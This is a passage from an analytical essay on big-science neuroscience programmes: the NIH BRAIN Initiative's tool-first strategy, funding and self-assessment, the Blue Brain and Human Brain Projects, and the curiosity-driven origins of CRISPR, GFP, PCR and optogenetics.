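The group asked for $4.5 billion from 2016 to 2025, according to the Society for Neuroscience (SfN), in *NIH Seeks $4.5 Billion Over 10 Years for BRAIN Initiative* (2014). The first five years would go mainly to developing technology and the next five to combining the new technologies to make discoveries. R&D World gives the yearly sums as up to $400 million in the first half and $500 million in the second, on top of what NIH already spent on neuroscience. The plan had seven priorities, which NIH's *Priority Areas* still lists:

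- Discovering diversity: identify the brain's cell types and find ways to reach each of them in experiments.
- Maps at multiple scales: chart the brain's connections, from synapses to the whole organ.
- The brain in action: record from many neurons at once.
- Demonstrating causality: switch neurons on or off and see what changes.
- Identifying fundamental principles: develop theory and methods of data analysis.
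- Advancing human neuroscience: build devices for people and learn from those who already have implants.
- From the BRAIN Initiative to the brain: combine all of this to explain how patterns of activity become perception, thought and action.

Only the last priority asks for an explanation of how the brain works, and it depends on the other six.

Bargmann argued for starting with tools because neuroscientists could see very small and very large things but little in between. When she presented the report, she said they had studied neurons one at a time for 60 years and imaged whole brains for 20, but "somewhere in between is where most cognition occurs" (quoted in Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed*). Yuste later made much the same argument against Krakauer's group.

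Terrence Sejnowski, another member of the working group, described how recording had improved in a talk covered by Scientific American's *U.S. Big Brain Project Takes Next Big Step*. In 1990 researchers could record from only one neuron at a time, and from one or two in a day, so a study of a single monkey could take a graduate student three or four years. By the time of his talk they could record from 100 or more at once. Recording neurons together is faster, and it can also show which ones fire together, which separate recordings from different days can't.

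### How much of the money went to questions

NIH began paying for discovery within the BRAIN Initiative's first five years. In 2014 it issued its first call for teams to study how neural circuits work, and by 2023 it had put about $1 billion into a family of "circuits programmes". NIH's BRAIN budgets over that period total roughly $3.7 billion, so a little over a quarter of the money went to work that was mostly question-first.

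Scientists applying to these programmes chose their own questions, but each project had to combine behaviour, recordings of neural activity over time, and quantitative methods. A later call, reproduced in NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative*, justified this with a passage from *BRAIN 2025* about using the new technologies "to study fundamental questions in neuroscience".

The most detailed assessment of the first decade is *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025, in eLife), which covers these circuits programmes. It reports that NIH gave $384 million to targeted awards for one laboratory or a few, $403 million to team awards, $100 million to studies of people in whom surgeons had access to the brain for recording or stimulation, and $65 million to computational tools. Because the assessment leaves out most of the tool-building,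 a good result would be evidence that NIH picked productive neuroscientists, but only weak evidence that building tools first had worked.

### What NIH staff measured

The authors all work for NIH, and several have helped run the programmes they assessed. They counted papers and citations up to 2023 and compared the awards with 127 ordinary R01s, NIH grants for projects that scientists propose without responding to a special call. The figures below are medians.

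| Type of award | Papers per award | Citations per award | Relative citation ratio per paper | Papers per $1M | Citations per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, pilot | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Targeted, full | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 2 | 14 |
| Team, exploratory | 9 | 132 | 1.5 | 3 | 38 |
| Team, full | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 2 | 195 |
| Human studies, exploratory | 11 | 212 | 2.5 | 5 | 62 |
| Human studies, full | 6 | 73 | 1.9 | 1 | 21 |
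| Computational tools | 9 | 79 | 1.2 | 7 | 23 |
| Ordinary R01 grants | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 5 | 117 |

The relative citation ratio compares a paper's citations with those of papers on related topics from the same year, and a ratio of 1.0 is typical. Most BRAIN awards had fewer citations than the ordinary grants but a higher ratio. The full team awards ranked highest on both measures.

The age of the papers explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a 2015 paper has 40 citations, which is typical for its topic and year, and a 2022 paper has 8, when 5 is typical. The older paper has five times as many citations, but its ratio to the typical figure is 1.0, while the newer paper's is 1.6. NIH's calls for targeted awards date from about 2017 onwards, and many of the projects were unfinished when the counting stopped, so their raw totals are low. Topic also matters, because the ordinary grants came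 from a pool that includes cellular and disease research, where a paper may have more readers who could cite it.

The ratio has the opposite weakness, because it describes a typical paper and does not reflect how many papers an award produced. A full targeted award had a better ratio than an ordinary grant but produced fewer than half as many papers. Team awards produced the most papers but cost far more, a median of $2.9 million a year against $0.6 million for a full targeted award. Team awards produced 2 papers per $1 million, compared with 5 for ordinary grants.

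The last column seems to contain a mistake that affects the main conclusion. In every BRAIN row, citations per $1 million equals citations per award divided by about 3.4, as if every award had cost $3.4 million. But full team awards cost $12.8 million each on average, and targeted pilots $0.6 million. Dividing by these averages, which Bader and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, gives about 52 citations per $1 million for the full team awards, not 195. That is less than half the figure for ordinary grants. This correction is rough because it divides a median by an average, and it understates the results of teams that had received money but not yet published. Still, it removes most of the support for the staff's conclusion that the programme was "fiscally efficient", at least for the teams.

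A reviewer asked for the comparison with ordinary grants because the first version, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, compared BRAIN papers only with typical papers in their field. The reviewer pointed out that work good enough to win a competitive grant will probably beat the average whoever funds it, so a ratio above 1.0 might show only that grant review selects good work. The reviewer guessed that this wasn't the whole explanation, and the comparison supports the guess, since ordinary grants had a ratio of only 1.1. But the comparison doesn't adjust for who won the awards. NIH may have given its team awards to laboratories that were already doing highly cited work and might have done equally well with ordinary grants.

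Bader and colleagues also counted how often a pilot project led to a larger award. Of the 17 original team projects, 59% won a full team award, and 76% won some further NIH grant. They compare this with NIH's overall success rate of 21.3% in 2023, but that rate is for single applications, and a team could apply several times. Their comparison with two older kinds of NIH centre and multi-part grant is fairer. Those grants won renewal 73% and 71% of the time, about the same as the BRAIN teams' 76%.

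None of these numbers measures understanding. A paper that fifty laboratories cite because it explains how a circuit works has the same citation count as one that fifty laboratories cite because they are trying to refute it. The assessment doesn't list the questions that the teams set out to answer or check which ones they answered, so it can't show whether the $1 billion improved anyone's understanding of the brain.

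### Three products

The cell census is the part of BRAIN most like the Human Genome Project. In December 2023 researchers published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorts about 4 million cells into roughly 5,300 groups according to which genes are active in them. Other laboratories use it to identify the kinds of cells they have recorded from. They also use related maps to make new tools, by finding stretches of DNA that are active in only one kind of cell and building them into harmless viruses that deliver genes to that kind alone.

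Like sparse autoencoders, however, the census lacks the genome's clear end point, because the number of groups depends partly on how finely researchers divide the cells. The data are also scattered. NIMH's *Data Archives for the BRAIN Initiative* puts BRAIN's stored data at nearly 14 petabytes in eight archives, and John Ngai, who directs the NIH office that runs BRAIN, has said that researchers must use several separate platforms to analyse related datasets.

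Calcium-imaging software is less famous but probably used more often. Biologists can engineer neurons to glow when they are active and film thousands of them through a microscope. The software finds each cell in the film, separates it from its overlapping neighbours and estimates when it fired. Several of the most popular programs from BRAIN's computational awards do this. Bader and colleagues measured popularity by counting "stars" on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but a star is more like a bookmark than a record of use. NIH required each of these projects to have intended users evaluate its tools, so the tools are more likely to have met a real need.

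The computational awards cost only $65 million and produced more papers per $1 million than any other kind, but their citation ratio was barely above that of ordinary grants. The NIH staff say that many people may use a tool that is not widely cited. That is plausible for software, which a laboratory can use daily but mention only once. If so, the assessment's main measure may be least accurate for the awards that were most clearly for tools.

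Speech prostheses are the product the public noticed most. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the parts of the brain that control the mouth and throat, and a computer learns to turn the activity there into words as the person tries to speak. The users are volunteers in small trials who have lost their speech through paralysis. For them the benefit is large and easy to verify, since anyone can compare the words on the screen with the words the person meant. But the decoder learns a statistical relationship between brain activity and words from many examples, and it can succeed even if no one can explain how the brain produces speech.

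Psychiatric uses are at an earlier stage. In *From Discovery to Hope* (2026), Caroline Montojo, who heads the Dana Foundation and sits on one of BRAIN's advisory groups, describes the work of Nanthia Suthana, a researcher with BRAIN funding. Suthana and her colleagues found activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, that accompanied traumatic memories in people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They then programmed implants to detect such activity and respond with stimulation. The pilot had only two patients and no control group, so it can show that the approach is feasible but not how well it works.

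### Who should get credit for Neuropixels

The Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle about as wide as a human hair, best answers Bargmann's complaint. The version published in 2017 has 960 recording sites along a centimetre of its length, and researchers can choose 384 to record from at once. One probe can follow hundreds of neurons in several brain regions simultaneously, which would have been an enormous undertaking in 1990.

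The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Wellcome Trust began jointly funding the probes' development in 2013, and imec, a Belgian microchip research centre, designed and made the probes with the scientists. NIH didn't pay for most of this development. It contributed largely afterwards, through grants for later versions and for laboratories that use the probes.

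One of those users is the International Brain Laboratory, which appears in Bader and colleagues' list of team awards. Wellcome and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, had backed it first. Twelve of its laboratories trained mice on the same task, turning a small wheel to move a pattern across a screen. They used Neuropixels probes to record more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice, and in 2025 they reported that activity related to the task, especially to movement and reward, was spread over much of the brain. BRAIN can fairly claim some of the credit for the experiment, but the probes would have existed without NIH grants.

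Whether Neuropixels counts as a BRAIN success depends on what "BRAIN" includes. In 2013 the White House named the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute as private partners in the initiative, so Neuropixels counts in the broad sense. The narrow sense, which covers only the public programme, matters more for deciding how a government agency should spend its money. Neuropixels is strong evidence that a few million dollars and a clear specification can produce a tool that a whole field needs, but poor evidence that the field needed a public programme of several billion dollars to get it. Still, the probes would be worth little if nobody could afford the experiments, and NIH grants paid for many of them.

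### What the first decade did not deliver

The second half of the decade was supposed to be about discovery, but the plans continued to emphasise tools. NIH (2019) published *BRAIN 2.0*, in which a second working group reviewed progress and proposed five large projects. Three were for tools or comprehensive data: ways to reach particular cell types in many species, an atlas of human brain cells and a connectome of the whole mouse brain. The other two were about memory and treating disorders of brain circuits. In 2026, NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative* proposed continuing to fund two lines of tool-building and merging them, because so many new technologies now belonged to both. Tools may still have been the bottleneck. But if a programme can always extend its technology phase, its backers never have to show that the tools led to discoveries.

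Krakauer's group would probably point to behaviour. The circuits awards required it from the beginning, but NIH started a programme to measure behaviour as precisely as neural activity only in 2023, nine years after the first grants. Bader and colleagues say the reason is that measures of behaviour had to catch up with measures of neurons, which comes close to conceding that the first decade's tools were better at measuring neurons than behaviour.

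Some critics think BRAIN wasn't tool-first enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establish a $100M National Lab of Neurotechnology for Brain Moonshots* notes that the initiative mostly funds small teams at existing institutions, and argues for a dedicated centre to build instruments too large and expensive for any of them. Neuropixels gives this argument some support, since a consortium developed it with an industrial-scale chip maker, although it did so without a national laboratory.

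The largest gap is in the seventh priority. Researchers can record, map and manipulate far more neurons than in 2013, but they have no general account of how neural activity becomes thought. Most treatments that depend on such an account have yet to be developed. NIH's latest road map, published in November 2025, lists treatments aimed at particular circuits as one of four goals for the next ten years. The others are linking the databases, understanding the human brain, and NeuroAI, the use of AI to study circuits and of circuits to improve AI. In The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding*, the neuroscientist Joshua Sanes calls the circuit treatments the clinical follow-up to 20 years of mapping.

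Sanes found the plan for human studies convincing but doubted that the United States could carry out the road map in the current political climate. Movshon, who had doubted the value of complete wiring diagrams, thought the road map reasonable but vague. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said. The two earlier reports came from working groups led by outside neuroscientists, whereas this one began as a survey of about 100 people who work for BRAIN in some capacity. It would have been better to start with people who didn't depend on the programme continuing, since whether it should continue is the main question about a tool programme.

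### The budget since 2023

Congress gave NIH roughly $4.3 billion for BRAIN over the ten years of the original plan, close to the $4.5 billion the working group had requested. But the funding was uneven, and it fell just as the discovery phase should have been at its peak.

| Fiscal year | NIH's BRAIN budget |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $680 million |
| 2024 | about $402 million |
| 2025 | $321 million |
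| 2026 | $429 million |

The cause was mostly the way BRAIN was funded. Its money came from NIH's ordinary budget and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different sum for each of ten years. In 2022 the ordinary budget supplied $468 million. In 2023 the Cures Act supplied an unusually large $450 million, and Congress cut the ordinary part to about $230 million. When the Cures money shrank the next year, Congress didn't restore the ordinary money. In 2025 the Cures share fell to $91 million, which the American Brain Coalition, an advocacy group, called a precipitous drop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes this as part of a $280 million reduction to brain research and precision medicine that brought spending down to the level set in the 2016 law.

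Congress raised the BRAIN Initiative's budget by a third for 2026, to $429 million. Of that, $195 million was the last instalment of Cures Act money, according to SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The increase may pay for fewer new projects than it seems to, because NIH now pays for several years of some grants at the outset, as The Transmitter reported. A grant of $1 million a year for five years then uses $5 million of the first year's budget instead of $1 million.

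In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for BRAIN for the following year, the amount the ordinary budget supplied in 2022 (The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*). The House committee's bill would raise NIH's total budget by only $100 million, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), so replacing BRAIN's $195 million within that total would require cuts elsewhere.

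The programme is still funding question-first work, on a smaller scale. On 31 August 2026 NIH invited teams of three to six investigators to apply for about $1 million a year each to study brain circuits, about a third of the former cost of a full team award. Applicants had 38 days, and one former recipient told The Transmitter that "a month is crazy" (*Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative*, 2026). As of November, federal spending was frozen at last year's levels until 11 December, when Congress must agree on the 2027 budget or extend that deadline again, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026).

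## The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects: simulation before theory

The planners of the BRAIN Initiative listed theory among their priorities, but the neuroscientist Henry Markram, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), thought theory could come last. He proposed to simulate brain tissue in great detail on a computer and learn how the tissue works from the simulation.

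Markram launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM in May 2005. The project first aimed to simulate a column of rat neocortex, a block of about 100,000 neurons in the brain's outer sheet that researchers considered a functional unit. In 2009 Markram said he could build a human brain in a supercomputer within ten years.

His method is "bottom-up", and it has four steps:

1. Measure the shapes, electrical behaviour and connections of a sample of neurons.
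2. Derive rules from the sample and use them to fill in whatever nobody has measured.
3. Simulate the whole piece of tissue on a supercomputer.
4. See whether its functions emerge, without having built any of them in.

The 2013 *Nature* editorial *Head start* describes the original plan as a simulation "without preconceived ideas" of how the circuits might organise themselves. The argument for this approach was that simpler models had failed. Markram's group pointed out that models that omit the differences between types of neuron and synapse can't explain what those differences are for.

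### A third of a cubic millimetre

The project's main result, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), took ten years. It modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, in the area that handles touch from the hind leg. The model has about 31,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Its neurons come in 55 shapes, with 8 million connections and 37 million synapses.

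They chose this tissue partly because laboratories had studied it thoroughly, but they still had to infer most of the model. In the table below, an axon is the fibre that carries a neuron's signals out, and dendrites are the branches that receive signals.

| Part of the model | What researchers had measured | How the group filled in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | More than 14,000 stained neurons, of which 2,052 were clear enough to classify and 1,009 to trace | Repaired the branches that slicing had cut off, then made copies with slightly altered branches |
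| Electrical behaviour | Responses of more than 3,900 neurons to injected current | Adjusted 13 kinds of ion channel until model cells fired like real ones, then reused the settings in similar cells |
| Connections | Spacing of contact points along axons, and synapses per connection for some pairs of cell types | Placed the cells in the volume, found about 640 million places where an axon came close to a dendrite, and kept 37 million |
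| Synapse strength | Recordings from connected pairs of cells, for a few types of connection | Applied averages for broad classes of connection |

The researchers therefore inferred the connections from where the branches ran and from statistics about real tissue, instead of tracing them as the fly consortium did.

In the paper's summary, the researchers claim that the simulations reproduce a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". They did adjust some parts of the model. Published synapse strengths gave responses that were too small, so they raised them until pairs of model cells matched pairs of real ones, by about three times for excitatory synapses and twice for inhibitory ones. They attributed the discrepancy to a known measurement error, and other groups had found a similar one. They did not adjust the assembled circuit to make it behave like tissue, which matters because a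 modeller with so many adjustable numbers could make a circuit do almost anything.

Some of the checks were impressive. The group predicted about 184 million synapses in the volume, including those from neurons outside it, and a separate estimate by electron microscopy gave 182 million. For ten types of connection that the group hadn't used to set the strengths, the correlation between model and tissue was 0.6, which is respectable but far from exact. Under conditions like those of a brain slice, the simulated circuit produced slow bursts of activity about once a second. Changing conditions such as the calcium level switched it abruptly from firing in unison to the more independent firing seen in awake animals.

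Putting all the data into one model also exposed contradictions that researchers could easily have missed by reading the papers separately. Published counts ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the synapses in the tissue. The group recounted and got about 109,000.

The largest gap was input from the rest of the brain. Neurons inside the model supplied only about 20% of its synapses. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, a 2024 study that used 211,712 neurons from an enlarged version, describes how modellers make up for the missing input by injecting random noise into every cell. An algorithm sets the strength of the noise so that the circuit's firing rates and its response to a touch on the whiskers are realistic. This is a form of tuning, so the 2015 claim doesn't extend to the enlarged model.

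### Why a copy is not an explanation

Critics usually complained that the 2015 model performed no task. A rat uses this piece of cortex to feel what its leg is touching. Nobody tested whether the model could distinguish one touch from another, so a realistic pattern of firing couldn't show that it had the properties that make the tissue useful. In Marr's terms, the model described how the tissue is implemented but not what it computes.

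In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) had already made a more general objection. They wrote that large simulations make little sense unless data constrain them and scientists use them to test precise hypotheses. They thought that much of the data, including a detailed connectome, was missing and, "most importantly", that nobody had formulated biological hypotheses for these simulations to test.

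The modellers therefore had no good way to decide which details to include. Markram's group sorted neurons by layer, shape and electrical behaviour because it lacked enough data on their genes and long-range connections. Having data on a property was a reason to include it, whether or not it mattered. If the group had cut the 13 kinds of ion channel to three and the slow bursts had continued, that would have shown that the other ten didn't matter for slow bursts. Nobody would know whether they mattered for feeling a touch until somebody built a model that could feel one.

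The fly model from Shiu's group used identical neurons, unlike Markram's, and still predicted the fly's feeding response. Most of the detail in Markram's neurons was evidently unnecessary for that prediction, and Shiu's group could find this out because it had a behaviour to check against. The comparison is a little unfair to Markram, since the fly researchers had a complete wiring diagram and nobody has one for a rat.

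A detailed simulation can still answer well-chosen questions. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* (2021) applied a simulated imaging technique to the 2015 model. Experimenters imaging real tissue see only the dye's total glow, which combines the voltages of many cells, but in a simulation researchers can look up what each cell contributed.

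Even a perfect simulation of a brain would not explain how the brain works. Neuroscientists who had one would be roughly where interpretability researchers are now, since those researchers already have the exact network they want to explain.

### The flagship and the open letter

In July 2010 the European Commission invited proposals for ten-year technology projects worth €1 billion each. Markram's Human Brain Project won in January 2013, alongside a project on graphene, and began that October, led by EPFL. Markram again said that researchers would be able to simulate the human brain at the cellular level within a decade. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal", as quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of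 an August 2023 Nature review.

Many neuroscientists joined without believing in that goal. Frégnac and Laurent say they and others signed up because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again, and trusted that everyone would work out the details together. They had some reason for this trust, since one of the 15 subprojects studied human cognition. According to Nature, its findings would guide how the simulator processed lower-level data, which gave the project a possible source of hypotheses.

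In spring 2014 the Human Brain Project's three-person executive committee, led by Markram, announced plans for the second phase that drastically cut experimental neuroscience and dissolved the cognitive subproject. The subproject's 18 principal investigators resigned. Markram later said that the dispute was over how to divide the funding.

On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter complaining about the project's management and scientific direction. More than 150 people signed at first, and more than 750 had signed by September. Haueis and Slaby describe how the signatories threatened a boycott unless an independent panel reviewed the project. The threat was serious because the plan relied on outside laboratories to raise about half of the money through "partnering projects".

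Some objections were about power. Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had given nearly all the design and management of a huge public project to one university and three investigators, two of whom worked there. The graphene project had put the leaders of all its subprojects on its board and caused little controversy. Neither was a neutral observer. Laurent had signed the letter, and in *Le projet européen The Human Brain Project aurait-il pu mieux faire ?* Frégnac explains that he had spent almost 15 years coordinating the biology in earlier European projects of this kind.

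Supporters replied that biologists had attacked the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and faced mostly technological problems. Their answer is convincing, since nobody could say how much of the brain a simulation had explained.

The project's directors began a mediation in September 2014, with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. In February 2015 the directors voted to replace the executive committee with a larger board. In March the mediators told the project to set goals it could reach within its lifetime, do fewer things, and bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience. Markram's committee no longer ran the flagship when the rat cortex paper appeared in October 2015. Katrin Amunts, who maps the anatomy of the human brain, became scientific director in 2016.

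### Where the billion went

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having received €607 million. Scientific American gives the European Union's share as €406 million, while the Commission's evaluators describe the whole amount as EU funding. The smaller figure fits the original plan better, because the EU had never promised to pay the full €1 billion planned for the project. In 2014 Frégnac and Laurent put the Commission's contribution to the core project at about €430 million, with partners expected to raise most of the rest.

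On those figures, the Commission paid fairly close to what it had planned, and most of the €400 million shortfall was in partner funding. The boycott may have contributed, but partner funding also depended on dozens of national agencies with their own priorities.

### Two verdicts

The Commission asked five outside scientists to judge the finished project, and their report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), is strongly positive. The panel gives most praise to a digital atlas of the human brain, whose more than 200 maps show how the boundaries of brain areas vary between people, and to EBRAINS, an online platform with about 160 tools for analysing brain data and running simulations. EBRAINS had about 8,500 users from some 1,500 institutions by September 2023, though the panel warns that such figures don't separate regular users from people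 who logged in once.

The external panel was not entirely independent, since its members had helped to monitor the project while it ran and all the interviewees they name worked on it. The panel credits the project with more than 3,000 publications but doesn't estimate what European neuroscientists would have produced with the same money in ordinary grants.

They also write that the project's virtual brain models "currently lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition". They found no major breakthroughs in the early cognitive work, and say the attempt to connect microscopic detail with behaviour is still at an early stage. They add that most researchers don't have the computing power to simulate large models cell by cell.

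Nature's reporter found scientists divided over the project. Frégnac, still a member, told her, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the open letter, had expected ten years' work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. David Hansel, who was never a member, said the project lacked a list of reasonable questions and its goal was basically to understand the brain. But John Ngai of the BRAIN Initiative defended gathering data without a hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain, and called EBRAINS a valuable tool. O'Leary thought the communities of scientists the project had created would last.

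The evaluators agree with Wolf and Hansel about most of the facts. Their verdicts differ mainly because they judged the project against different goals. The project's grant proposal promised a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The evaluators mostly judged the infrastructure, which exists and has users, while Wolf and Hansel judged the understanding that was supposed to come with it.

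### The goal and the by-products

The project failed at its best-known goal, simulating a human brain cell by cell. Nobody has done this, and nobody had come close by 2023. The value of the project's by-products is a separate question, and some of them had little to do with the original idea.

The most promising medical application is a model of epilepsy. Drugs don't work for some patients, so surgeons try to remove the tissue where their seizures start. Viktor Jirsa's group builds a network from a patient's brain scans and gives each brain region a small set of equations that can produce seizures. The researchers adjust the model to match recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain, then use it to estimate where the seizures begin. A trial in France recruited 356 people to test whether this improves surgery, and Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for its results in 2024. Because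 Jirsa's group had a precise question, it could leave out any detail it didn't need, including individual neurons. This is close to the opposite of Markram's method.

Other products of the flagship predate it. It paid to turn SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two existing computers whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, into services that any researcher could use. Amunts and her colleagues published BigBrain, the detailed reconstruction of a single human brain that is now part of the atlas, a few months before the flagship began. The project deserves credit for developing these tools and making them available, but a funder who wanted an atlas and a shared platform could have paid for them directly, without a promise to simulate the brain.

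EBRAINS nearly lost its funding. The Commission rejected a request for €38 million in March 2023, reopened the call that June, and later granted the same sum to run the platform from 2024 to 2026. Infrastructure needs funding for as long as people use it, which can be longer than a flagship's ten years.

Blue Brain, which had continued separately in Switzerland, closed in December 2024 after almost 20 years. A non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, January 2026) describes the physiology of the enlarged cortex model. Part of that model is free to download, so researchers with a specific question about cortical tissue can now try it at little cost.

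## Where CRISPR, GFP, PCR and optogenetics came from

Far more biologists rely on CRISPR, GFP, PCR and optogenetics than on EBRAINS, though no flagship programme set out to produce any of them. Each uses a molecule from a microbe or a jellyfish, found by people who were mostly curious about the organism.

### Repeated DNA in microbes

CRISPR lets biologists cut DNA at a place they choose. Its history begins in 1987 with Yoshizumi Ishino, a new postdoctoral researcher at Osaka University. *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* describes the gene he was studying in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which changes one form of an enzyme into another. Near the gene he found a short sequence that repeated several times, with a different stretch of DNA, now called a spacer, between repeats, but he didn't know what the repeated sequence was for.

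In the early 1990s, Francisco Mojica was a doctoral student in Spain, studying how salt affects the growth of a microbe that lives in very salty water. He found repeats of about 30 letters in its DNA, then found Ishino's paper by searching the literature by hand, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. The two microbes are only distantly related, so he suspected the arrangement did something important. In 2005 he and others reported that some spacers matched the DNA of viruses that infect microbes, and he proposed that the repeats were part of an immune system.

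Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and their colleagues tested this in 2007. They worked for Danisco, a food-ingredients company that sold bacteria for making yoghurt and cheese. Viruses that infect these bacteria can ruin a batch. The team infected the bacteria and found that the survivors had acquired new spacers copied from the virus. Adding or removing a spacer changed the bacteria's resistance accordingly.

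Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna were also studying how bacteria defend themselves. In 2012 they showed that a bacterial protein, Cas9, uses two short pieces of RNA to find and cut matching DNA. They joined the two pieces into a single guide RNA, so researchers could aim the protein at a new target by changing about 20 letters of the guide. Geneticists already had proteins that cut chosen sequences, but they had to design a new protein for every target, so they immediately saw how useful Cas9 could be. By early 2013, several groups had used it to edit human cells.

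### A glowing jellyfish

Osamu Shimomura wanted to know what makes the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* glow. In the summer of 1961 he and Frank Johnson collected about 10,000 of them off the coast of Washington State and extracted a protein that gives off blue light when it binds calcium. In their 1962 paper they also mentioned a second protein, now called green fluorescent protein (GFP), which looked green under ultraviolet light. Shimomura later worked out which part of GFP produces the colour, but he wasn't looking for a tool.

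In the 1980s, Douglas Prasher, at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, saw that if a biologist attached the GFP gene to another gene, a cell would glow wherever it made that gene's protein. NIH turned down his proposal. He cloned the GFP gene with a small grant from the American Cancer Society, published the sequence in 1992, and then ran out of money. He sent copies of the gene to colleagues who had asked for it, including Martin Chalfie.

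Chalfie, who had traced the worm's touch neurons, had heard about GFP at a seminar in 1989. He wanted to see which cells use a given gene, and the usual methods meant killing the animal and staining it. The worm is transparent, so a glowing protein would be visible in the living animal. Nobody knew whether GFP needed other jellyfish proteins to glow. Chalfie's group put the gene into bacteria and then into the worm's touch neurons, and both glowed green. They published the result in 1994. Roger Tsien, who had also received the gene, then altered the protein to make it brighter and produce other colours.

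Prasher had the idea of using GFP as a marker and isolated its gene, but he was the one who couldn't get funding. The protein had already been discovered, and he couldn't yet show that it would work in another animal. It is easy to see why funders might neglect work at this stage, though one case doesn't establish that they do.

### Bacteria from a hot spring

The microbiologist Thomas Brock wanted to know the highest temperature at which anything can live in water. In 1966 he and a student, Hudson Freeze, collected bacteria from a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park. In 1969 they named one of the bacteria *Thermus aquaticus* and deposited it in a public collection, where anyone could order a sample. In 1976 a group in Cincinnati purified Taq polymerase, the enzyme the bacterium uses to copy its DNA.

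PCR itself began elsewhere. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, was trying in 1983 to find a way of reading a single letter at a known place in someone's DNA. He realised that he could copy the stretch around it over and over:

1. Heat the DNA to about 95 °C, so that its two strands separate.
2. Cool it, so that short pieces of manufactured DNA, called primers, stick to either end of the stretch.
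3. Let a DNA-copying enzyme fill in the rest of each strand.
4. Repeat.

Each PCR cycle can at most double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into up to about a billion (2³⁰). In 1985, Mullis's colleagues at Cetus published the first application, a test for the sickle cell mutation.

That version used an enzyme from *E. coli*, which the heating destroyed, so somebody had to add more in every cycle. Taq polymerase survives the heat. By 1988 the Cetus group had shown that one dose lasted the whole reaction, so a machine could run it. Taq also works at a higher temperature, at which primers are less likely to stick in the wrong place. Mullis already had a working method and knew what it lacked before Brock's bacterium made PCR practical, so the popular story that PCR came out of a hot spring is only half right.

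### Algae that swim towards light

In a 1979 article, Francis Crick wrote that neuroscientists needed a way to control one type of brain cell without affecting the others. Twenty years later, he suggested in a lecture that "the ideal signal would be light", but admitted that the idea seemed "rather farfetched" (quoted in *State-of-the-Art Techniques to Causally Link Neural Plasticity to Functional Recovery*).

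By then Peter Hegemann had spent more than a decade studying the protein that would make optogenetics possible, for a different reason. In 1984 Kenneth Foster had shown that *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled pond alga, finds light using a rhodopsin, the kind of light-sensitive protein found in human eyes. Hegemann had been studying rhodopsins in other microbes, where competition was stiff, and he joined Foster because he wanted to work on "an exotic organism and an exotic topic", as he says in The Scientist's *The Chance Discovery that Revolutionized Neuroscience*.

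Hegemann's attempts to purify the alga's protein failed, because the cells make little of it and it is unstable. But electrical recordings showed that the alga's response to a flash began within about half a millisecond, more than twenty times faster than in a human eye, according to The New Indian Express' *The Nobel that lit up the brain* (2026). In the eye, light sets off a chain of reactions that ends at an ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles through the cell's membrane. Hegemann concluded that one protein in the alga probably both detected the light and acted as the channel. Many of his colleagues doubted this, because no known channel responded directly to light.

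In 2001 Suneel Kateriya, in Hegemann's group, found two promising genes in a databank of the alga's DNA. Japanese researchers had mapped that DNA, according to Hindustan Times' *The Nobel for medicine goes to lighting up the brain*. Nobody had made the databank for this purpose, but it got Hegemann past a problem that years of biochemistry hadn't solved. Georg Nagel put the genes into frog eggs, and both produced channels that opened in the light. Hegemann and Nagel (2013) recall in *From channelrhodopsins to optogenetics* that in 2003 they also tried the second, channelrhodopsin-2, in human kidney cells and suggested using it to control other cells.

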